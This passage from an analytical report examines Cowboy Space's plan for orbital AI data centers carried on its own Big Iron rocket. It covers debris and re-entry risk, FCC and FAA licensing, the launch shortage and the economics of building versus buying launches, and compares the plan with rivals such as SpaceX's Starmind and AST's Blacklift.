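The FCC decided in SpaceX's case that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. Unless a court or Congress disagrees, objections on these grounds are unlikely to stop Cowboy Space.

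### Why debris lasts so long at this height

Objects in low orbit eventually fall because traces of air slow them down. At 800 kilometers the air is roughly 50 times thinner than at 500, so the same object takes far longer to come down. A light object with a large surface comes down sooner than a compact one because it hits more air for its weight.

| Height | Compact satellite or fragment | Dead Big Iron satellite, tumbling with its wings attached |
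|---|---|---|
| 700 km | several decades | about a decade |
| 800 km | a century or more | a few decades |
| 1,000 km | a thousand years or more | a century or more |

These are rough estimates, because the upper atmosphere expands and shrinks with the Sun's activity. An FCC rule gives operators five years after the end of a mission to dispose of a satellite. A dead Big Iron satellite would probably take longer than that to fall, even from 700 kilometers, so the company has to bring its satellites down while they still work.

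SpaceX's license is least reassuring for Cowboy Space on the question of debris. Canales, who used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed SpaceX's application, reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometers. SpaceX can start with its lower satellites and settle the debris plan for the rest later. Cowboy Space has no lower satellites to start with, because it has asked only for orbits between 700 and 1,000 kilometers.

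The new rules let the FCC grant a license on the condition that it approves the debris plan later. A conditional license may be the most likely result for Cowboy Space. The company could tell investors it had a license, but it couldn't start service until it had shown how it would dispose of its satellites.

### How likely are collisions?

The fleet would be a much greater collision hazard than the number of satellites suggests, because each one would be very large. The solar cells alone would cover about 4,300 square meters on each satellite, or 86 square kilometers across the fleet. A current Starlink satellite has a surface area of about 116 square meters, so the fleet would have as much area as about 740,000 Starlinks.

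At an altitude of around 800 kilometers, there is roughly one tracked object for every 20 million cubic kilometers of space. If a satellite exposed 2,000 square meters to objects approaching at 10 kilometers per second and never moved out of the way, a tracked object would hit it about once every 32 years. Its chance of being hit within five years would be 15 percent, or about 150 times the 1-in-1,000 limit. A full fleet of 20,000 such satellites would be hit about 600 times a year.

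The satellites would have to dodge large objects, and the FCC generally treats the risk of hitting one as zero while a satellite can maneuver. But a satellite with 60-meter wings can't maneuver sharply. It also can't dodge fragments about a centimeter wide, which are far more numerous and mostly too small to track. Many of these would only punch a hole in a wing, but one that hit the hull could disable the satellite and leave it stuck in orbit.

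Cowboy Space would also share this region of space with other operators. SpaceX's license covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, and other companies want dawn-dusk orbits too, although New Space Economy reports that Cowboy Space chose its orbits partly to reduce overlap with other proposed systems.

Satellites traveling the same way around a dawn-dusk orbit pass each other slowly. If some travel north on the dawn side and others travel north on the dusk side, the two groups meet almost head-on over the equator, at nearly 15 kilometers per second. Using both kinds of orbit would give Cowboy Space more launch opportunities and spread out the eclipses, but the company would have to keep the two groups at different heights. It would also need the cooperation of other operators in the same region.

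Nobody has managed satellite traffic on this scale. Secure World Foundation counted around 16,000 active satellites in low orbit in July, so Cowboy Space's fleet alone would more than double the total. The US government's new traffic coordination system was not yet fully operational.

### Bringing the satellites down

At the end of its life, a 22-tonne satellite at 800 kilometers would need about 1.5 tonnes of ammonia to drop into thicker air.

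The operator would also want to choose where the satellite falls. Weak thrusters lower the orbit so gradually that the satellite could come down almost anywhere along its path. To aim for an empty part of the Pacific, it needs one strong final push. Slowing 22 tonnes by about 45 meters per second in half an hour takes around 550 newtons of thrust, far more than most satellites have. A Big Iron satellite could get close to that if it used nearly all of its megawatt to heat ammonia. Its unusual amount of power could therefore make it safer, but the company would have to build thrusters that large, and a satellite that had already failed couldn't use them.

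Aiming the re-entry matters because parts of the stage would probably reach the ground. Stainless steel melts at about 1,400 °C, more than twice the melting point of aluminum, so it often survives re-entry. In May 2020, a Chinese rocket stage of about 20 tonnes re-entered uncontrolled, and pieces landed in villages in Ivory Coast.

The risk to people is easy to estimate:

expected casualties = population density × danger area

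The danger area is the ground where surviving pieces could hit someone. The Earth averages about 16 people per square kilometer, so keeping the risk from a random re-entry below 1 in 10,000 requires a danger area of no more than about 6 square meters. One piece of steel the size of a door would account for two-thirds of that.

| Danger area per satellite | Risk from each re-entry | Expected casualties from 4,000 re-entries a year |
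|---|---|---|
| 6 m² | 1 in 10,000 | one every 2.5 years |
| 60 m² | 1 in 1,000 | 4 a year |

If the company steered 99 percent of its satellites into the ocean, the second figure would fall to about one casualty every 25 years. Controlled re-entry would therefore be nearly essential for the full fleet. For a fleet of ten, with two re-entries a year, the risk would be small with or without it.

Satellites that burn up leave material in the atmosphere. If 4,000 satellites re-entered each year, at 22 tonnes each, they would bring down 88,000 tonnes. Meteors bring in perhaps 15,000 tonnes a year, though estimates vary widely. Meteors add iron to the upper atmosphere but very little aluminum, which satellites commonly contain. Burning aluminum forms tiny oxide particles that may help destroy ozone, and the heat of re-entry also creates nitrogen oxides. Secure World Foundation says nobody yet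 fully understands the effects of re-entries on this scale. A steel hull probably does less damage to the ozone layer than an aluminum one of the same weight, but it is more dangerous to people on the ground.

### Permission to launch

An FCC license doesn't cover launches, so Cowboy Space also needs an FAA license to fly Big Iron, and another if it runs its own launch sites. The FAA limits the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 for each launch. One license can cover many flights, so the company wouldn't need a new one for each launch, even if it launched every two hours.

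Big Iron's upper stage is awkward to regulate because it is both a rocket part and a satellite. The FAA normally oversees rockets, and the FCC oversees satellites' debris plans. The Commerce Department might also get involved because, according to Secure World Foundation, it is under a presidential order to develop a process for approving space activities that existing rules don't clearly cover, which could include orbital data centers.

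The environmental review of launch sites could be the slowest part of regulatory approval. The FAA normally has to study a new site's environmental effects before it grants a license, and each study covers a limited number of launches. Canales calculates that SpaceX has approval or clearance for about 145 Starship launches a year at three sites, an average of 48 per site. If regulators allowed Cowboy Space the same number per site, 4,000 launches a year would require 83 sites. Regulators might allow more because Big Iron is much smaller than Starship, but with ten sites, each would need approval for 400 launches a year.

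The government is trying to make these reviews easier. In summer 2026 the FAA proposed to waive some legal requirements for commercial space projects, according to CSE's *FAA NPRM Waiver of Environmental Rules at Launch Sites* (2026). PEER's *Groups Demand FAA Reject Rule Waiving Environmental Requirements for Commercial Rocket Launches* (2026) objects that the proposal would undermine 13 laws that protect wildlife, water and public health. In an August 20 memorandum, the president told agencies to look for ways to expand launch and re-entry sites, ExecutiveGov reports.

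If the FAA adopts the waiver, Cowboy Space could save a lot of time, though opponents might challenge the waiver in court. The company would still have to meet the safety rules and find land with a clear path over the ocean. For a first flight in 2028, an existing pad would be quickest, because its owner may already have completed much of the environmental work. But the FAA can't assess the safety of a flight path until Cowboy Space has chosen a pad.

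## Is it better to build a rocket or to buy launches?

For the first satellites it would be better to buy, if Cowboy Space could find a seller, which is very hard in late 2026. A fleet of 20,000 is different, because no launch company could sell 4,000 launches a year. But Cowboy Space has designed a satellite that can fly only on Big Iron, so it has to finish the rocket before it can launch even one. (Figures without a named source are approximate or are calculations from stated assumptions.)

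Bhatt and Yaffe give three reasons for building it:

- **Launches are scarce.** Yaffe told Woodburn that capacity is "at a premium right now, if available at all".
- **Launch companies put their own satellites first.** According to Data Center Frontier, Bhatt expects this to keep capacity tight for years.
- **A rocket stage that becomes the satellite saves weight.** Nobody has to lift the same metal twice.

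The claims about the launch market are mostly right. The weight saving is real but small.

### Can anyone still buy a Falcon 9?

Hardly anyone can still buy a Falcon 9 launch, though SpaceX has not formally announced the rocket's retirement. *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* (Foust, 2026) reports that executives at a Paris conference in September said privately that it was now effectively impossible to buy one for a commercial mission. Eight sources told Reuters (2026) that at least seven spacecraft companies had heard the rocket was fully booked until 2028 or 2029.

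Accounts differ on when the bookings stop. SatNews' *SpaceX Limits Future Commercial Rideshare Bookings Past 2028 Amid Severe Manifest Saturation* (2026) gives late 2028 for shared small-satellite flights. Dominik (2026), in *A New Era for Space Launch?*, gives the end of 2028 for Falcon 9 in general. Halliwell (2026), in *I booked the first used Falcon 9 booster*, writes that customers have already taken most of the slots up to around 2030. Halliwell now invests in space companies, including some that need launches. The date makes little difference to Cowboy Space because it won't have a full-size satellite before late 2028.

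SpaceX told investors in May that it expected Falcon 9 launches to decrease, but that the rocket would remain important for NASA crews and national security. Musk has linked the wind-down to Starship flying reliably several times a week, according to Starlust's *SpaceX plans on 'winding down Falcon' once Starship becomes operational*. Falcon 9 may therefore fly for longer if Starship is late. The Journal of Space Commerce (2026) advised companies in May to plan for the possibility that Falcon 9 prices last through 2028, and to check which milestones they could still meet if Starship were delayed by 18 to 24 months.

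### What about the other rockets?

Dominik reports that Starship had flown 14 times by late October and had put payloads into orbit once. According to Foust, SpaceX caught the upper stage on the next flight, in November, after 22 and a half hours, but again failed to catch the booster. Even when Starship flies regularly, it may not suit everyone, because at first it will have a slot-shaped door that works for the flat satellites SpaceX builds but not for bulkier ones. SpaceX has offered a version with a larger door, but it's unclear when customers could use it.

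The alternatives are in worse shape:

- **New Glenn:** Blue Origin traced the May pad explosion to a liquid oxygen valve in a first-stage engine, The Space Review reports. It had hoped to fly again in 2026 but now expects early 2027. It wants a larger version to fly more than 100 times a year, but has given no date for reaching that rate.
- **Vulcan:** The November failure destroyed 40 of Amazon's internet satellites, according to SatNews. The Space Force had earlier moved six national security launches from Vulcan to SpaceX.
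- **Neutron:** In February, Rocket Lab delayed the first flight to late 2026, as ERPS's *2026 02 News* (2026) records. A $150 million Pentagon loan is now meant to help it build more of the rockets.
- **Nova:** Stoke is also working on a larger version that could carry 15 tons to low orbit, Dinner reports.

A first flight won't end the shortage, because a company then has to build enough rockets to fly often. Halliwell estimates that Neutron and Terran R may not fly regularly until 2033 or 2034.

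So launches are scarce and may stay scarce into the 2030s. But Halliwell's estimate allows 12 to 13 years from announcement to regular flights, since Rocket Lab and Relativity announced their rockets in 2021. At that pace, Big Iron would not fly regularly until 2038 or 2039, when all of these competitors should have had years to expand.

### Do launch companies favor their own satellites?

SpaceX increasingly uses its rockets to launch its own satellites. Starlink missions rose from 54 percent of Falcon 9 flights in 2020 to about 79 percent in 2026, according to Reuters. SpaceX has good reason to do this, since analysts estimate that a Starlink mission on Starship could bring in tens of millions of dollars more revenue than launching a customer's payload. SpaceX will also need Starship for Starmind satellites and NASA's Moon program.

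SpaceX has still launched competitors' satellites. It carries AST's BlueBird satellites, three at a time, although AST competes with Starlink to connect ordinary phones. It also launched Reason-1. SpaceX seems to sell spare capacity to almost anyone, but it may have much less to sell in future.

Orbital computing makes Bhatt's worry more serious, because SpaceX would be both Cowboy Space's supplier and its largest competitor. SpaceX could put Cowboy Space at a disadvantage without refusing to launch its satellites, by charging it a normal commercial price while launching Starmind at cost.

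### How much metal does the design save?

Using the rocket stage as part of the satellite saves about 2.5 tonnes per satellite, or a tenth of the mass that would otherwise go to orbit. In the lightest estimate, Big Iron's satellite weighs 22 tonnes, including 7.5 tonnes for the rocket stage. The stage can serve as the orbital data center's frame and part of its radiator, but the main engine and huge empty propellant tanks are of little use to it.

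Suppose a satellite launched on another company's rocket needed 2.5 tonnes of frame and extra radiator panel to do the same job. With 14.5 tonnes of equipment, it would weigh 17 tonnes. A rocket with a similar throwaway stage would then have to put 24.5 tonnes into orbit, including the stage, compared with 22 tonnes for Big Iron.

That saving is worth having on a rocket that discards its upper stage, but it gives much less of an advantage over Starship. Although SpaceX has to lift Starship's heavy upper stage on every flight, it doesn't have to build a new one each time if reuse works.

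The weight argument also doesn't require Cowboy Space to build the whole rocket. It could develop the upper stage and buy the booster. Northrop Grumman did something similar in 2022, when it hired Firefly to build a new first stage for its Antares rocket. Cowboy Space would have to find a willing partner and design around the partner's booster, but it wouldn't have to develop the nine-engine first stage or the landing system.

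### At what price would buying be cheaper?

Buying launches would be cheaper than building a rocket at prices below about $940 per kilogram, even before counting the cost of developing Big Iron. This assumes the earlier guess of $11 million per launch once Cowboy Space routinely reuses its boosters. The stage adds $7.5 million at a building cost of $1,000 per kilogram, for a total of $18.5 million. A customer who bought a launch would instead pay for 17 tonnes of lift and $2.5 million of frame and panels. The computers, solar wings and other equipment cost the same either way.

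The last column assumes that Big Iron costs $1 billion to develop, as much as Stoke raised in its latest round.

| Launch price per kg | Bought launch and frame | Big Iron launch and stage | Satellites needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 | $60 million | $18.5 million | 24 |
| $1,500 | $28 million | $18.5 million | 105 |
| $940 | $18.5 million | $18.5 million | never |
| $300 | $7.6 million | $18.5 million | never |

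The real numbers of satellites would be higher, because Big Iron's first flights would cost far more than $11 million each.

If launch prices stay near today's, the rocket pays for itself fairly quickly. But Cowboy Space has to commit the money now, and forecasts for Starship are well below $940 per kilogram. SatNews cites a projection of about $100 per kilogram. Halliwell reports that the satellite maker K2 Space puts the launch cost of its two-tonne Gravitas satellite at roughly $7.2 million, compared with an estimated $600,000, or $300 per kilogram, if Starship delivers the promised savings.

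These prices are usually for an orbit that is easier to reach than the one Cowboy Space needs. If Starship can carry 100 tonnes to low orbit, it might carry 60 to a low sun-synchronous orbit, from which satellites could climb the rest of the way with their own thrusters. A price of $300 would then become $500, still below the break-even point.

However, SpaceX has no reason to pass on most of its savings from Starship while other rockets are scarce. A price of $1,500 could last for years, in which case Big Iron would pay for itself after about 100 satellites. Cowboy Space wouldn't reach that number before about 2034, even if its launches doubled every year.

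### Could anyone sell launches for 20,000 satellites?

The commercial launch market today has no room for 20,000 satellites of about 20 tonnes each, which SatNews calls the strong part of Cowboy Space's case for building its own rocket.

With 60 tonnes of spare capacity, Starship could carry three of the 17-tonne satellites at once, if they fitted through its door. Maintaining the full fleet would then take about 1,330 Starship launches a year instead of 4,000 Big Iron launches. But SpaceX has approval or clearance for only about 145 Starship launches a year. If Cowboy Space got all of them, it could maintain about 2,200 satellites.

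So a company that needs 20,000 satellites can't plan to buy all its launches, but it might be able to buy enough for the first ten or the first hundred. Ten satellites would need four Starship launches, and a hundred would need 34, spread over several years. SpaceX or Blue Origin might sell that many by the early 2030s, which is also when Big Iron is likely to make its first flight.

### What are the rivals doing?

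Starcloud and Google plan to buy launches, while SpaceX and Blue Origin already have rockets.

| Company | Power per satellite | Number planned | Rocket | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy Space | 1 MW | up to 20,000 | Big Iron, its own | first flight in late 2028 |
| SpaceX (Starmind) | 150–250 kW | up to 1 million | Starship, its own | first Nvidia rack in orbit in 2027 |
| Blue Origin | not published | over 50,000 | New Glenn, its own | none for full service |
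| Starcloud | about 200 kW | 88,000 | Starship, bought | after Starship opens to customers |
| Google with Planet | not published | 2 for a test, 81 in a proposed cluster | bought | test as early as 2027 |

Google's approach costs the least to try. Data Center Frontier reports that Google would use two test satellites to examine radiation, laser links and how well the satellites share AI work. Google can then wait for cheaper launches if the results are good, or stop without having paid to build a rocket if they are bad.

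Starcloud needs Starship to become cheap, and it plans to buy its launches from SpaceX, the company behind Starmind. Starcloud has the most to lose if Bhatt is right about how SpaceX will treat competitors.

SpaceX's Starmind is the closest match to Cowboy Space's plan, because SpaceX also makes both the rocket and the satellites. SpaceX is much further along with both, and has a license, a rocket that has reached orbit, factories that build thousands of satellites a year, and income from Starlink. Owning a rocket would make Cowboy Space less dependent on SpaceX but wouldn't give it a cost advantage over SpaceX. If Starship becomes cheap to fly, Starmind could undercut Cowboy Space even if SpaceX never sells cheap launches to anyone else.

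### Why AST is building one too

AST has the same launch problem as Cowboy Space but a stronger reason to build its own rocket, because it already builds satellites in a Texas factory and has partnerships with phone companies. "We're not doing this thing because we like rockets," its chief executive, Abel Avellan, said at the unveiling of Blacklift, according to Foust.

AST is paying $1.3 billion in a deal for Firefly's engines. Of that, $800 million is for the license to make them, $250 million is for the engines themselves and $250 million is for engineering help. AST raised more than $1 billion in debt over the summer for partnerships or acquisitions, and for a time it seemed it would buy a launch company instead.

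The design still has risks. Blacklift has three stages, where two are usual for low orbit, and AST had no rocket hardware to show at the unveiling. But AST is building it to launch more BlueBirds, which already work, and if Blacklift is late, AST can keep flying them on Falcon 9 and later on New Glenn.

Cowboy Space can't buy launches for its current design. Its satellite is the top of its own rocket, Big Iron, and at a guessed length of 25 meters it would be too long for Starship's payload bay. A two-year delay to Big Iron would therefore delay the first megawatt by two years, and a failure in flight would hold up the whole constellation until the company found and fixed the fault.

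The company acknowledges some of this in the legal notice at the end of Yaffe's slides. It says its long-term business is "heavily dependent" on having its own rocket, and that failure to develop one "would force a continued reliance on third-party providers", with "limited capacity, manifest uncertainty, and unfavorable cost structures". This may understate the problem, because Cowboy Space would have to redesign the satellite before another company could launch it.

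### One company, several industries

Data Center Frontier finds the plan "internally coherent" but points out that rocket engines, launch operations, cooling, laser communication and AI computing are each an industry of their own. Cowboy Space wants to enter all of them at once. Money it spends on turbopumps can't go toward radiators or finding out how long GPUs last in orbit.

SatNews sees more of an opportunity in this. It lists four bottlenecks for orbital computing: launch supply, heat, moving data and cost. In its view, Cowboy Space is betting that owning the rocket will let it solve all four. If the bet works, vertical integration (one company making everything) "becomes the moat" that keeps competitors out. If it fails, it will have shown, at great expense to investors, that some specialization is necessary.

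Building a rocket would certainly help with launch supply, and it might help with cost if Starship stays expensive for outside customers. It would do little about heat, because the hull can shed less than a quarter of a megawatt, and it would not help move data through clouds. It would also give Cowboy Space a smaller competitive advantage than SatNews suggests, because SpaceX already has its own rockets.

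SpaceX is the best argument for vertical integration, because controlling its own launches let it grow Starlink so fast. But SpaceX flew Falcon 9 for nine years, mostly for paying customers, before it launched the first large batch of Starlink satellites in 2019. By then the rocket was reliable and its boosters were landing. Cowboy Space wants its own rocket's first flight to carry the first satellite.

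### Can Big Iron earn money from other customers?

With Big Iron Express, Cowboy Space is following SpaceX's example. Outside customers could help pay for the rocket, and each of their flights would give the company more practice. The shortage of launches should make some customers willing to try a new rocket.

The upper stage would presumably stay attached to the customer's payload and supply up to a megawatt of electricity, so the customer would be renting most of a satellite rather than buying an ordinary launch. Very few existing payloads need nearly that much power. The likely customers would be other computing companies, or governments that want very powerful radars or lasers. Most satellite operators just want a rocket to release their satellite in the right orbit, and Cowboy Space has not said whether it would do that.

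Cowboy Space could sell launches to customers at a profit. If it charged $75 million, about the public price of a Falcon 9, it would lose money on the first flight, which might cost $102 million without chips. If costs fell by 20 percent each time the total number of flights doubled, it would make a profit from the third flight, before counting development. But if customers wait for a finished rocket, their payments will come too late to help finish it.

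Big Iron would also lose some of the simplicity of a single-purpose rocket if it served outside customers. Radars and lasers would have different weights, vibration limits and perhaps orbits, and each Express flight would use a rocket that could have carried one of Cowboy Space's own data centers.

A cheaper hedge would be a smaller satellite that more rockets could carry. A 250-kilowatt version, a quarter the size of the 17-tonne design, would weigh a little over 4 tonnes, light enough for Neutron, Nova or Ariane 6. Four of them would cost more than one large satellite, and launches would still be hard to get. But Cowboy Space could test its wings, radiators and racks in orbit while it developed Big Iron, and it would still have something to launch if the rocket were late.
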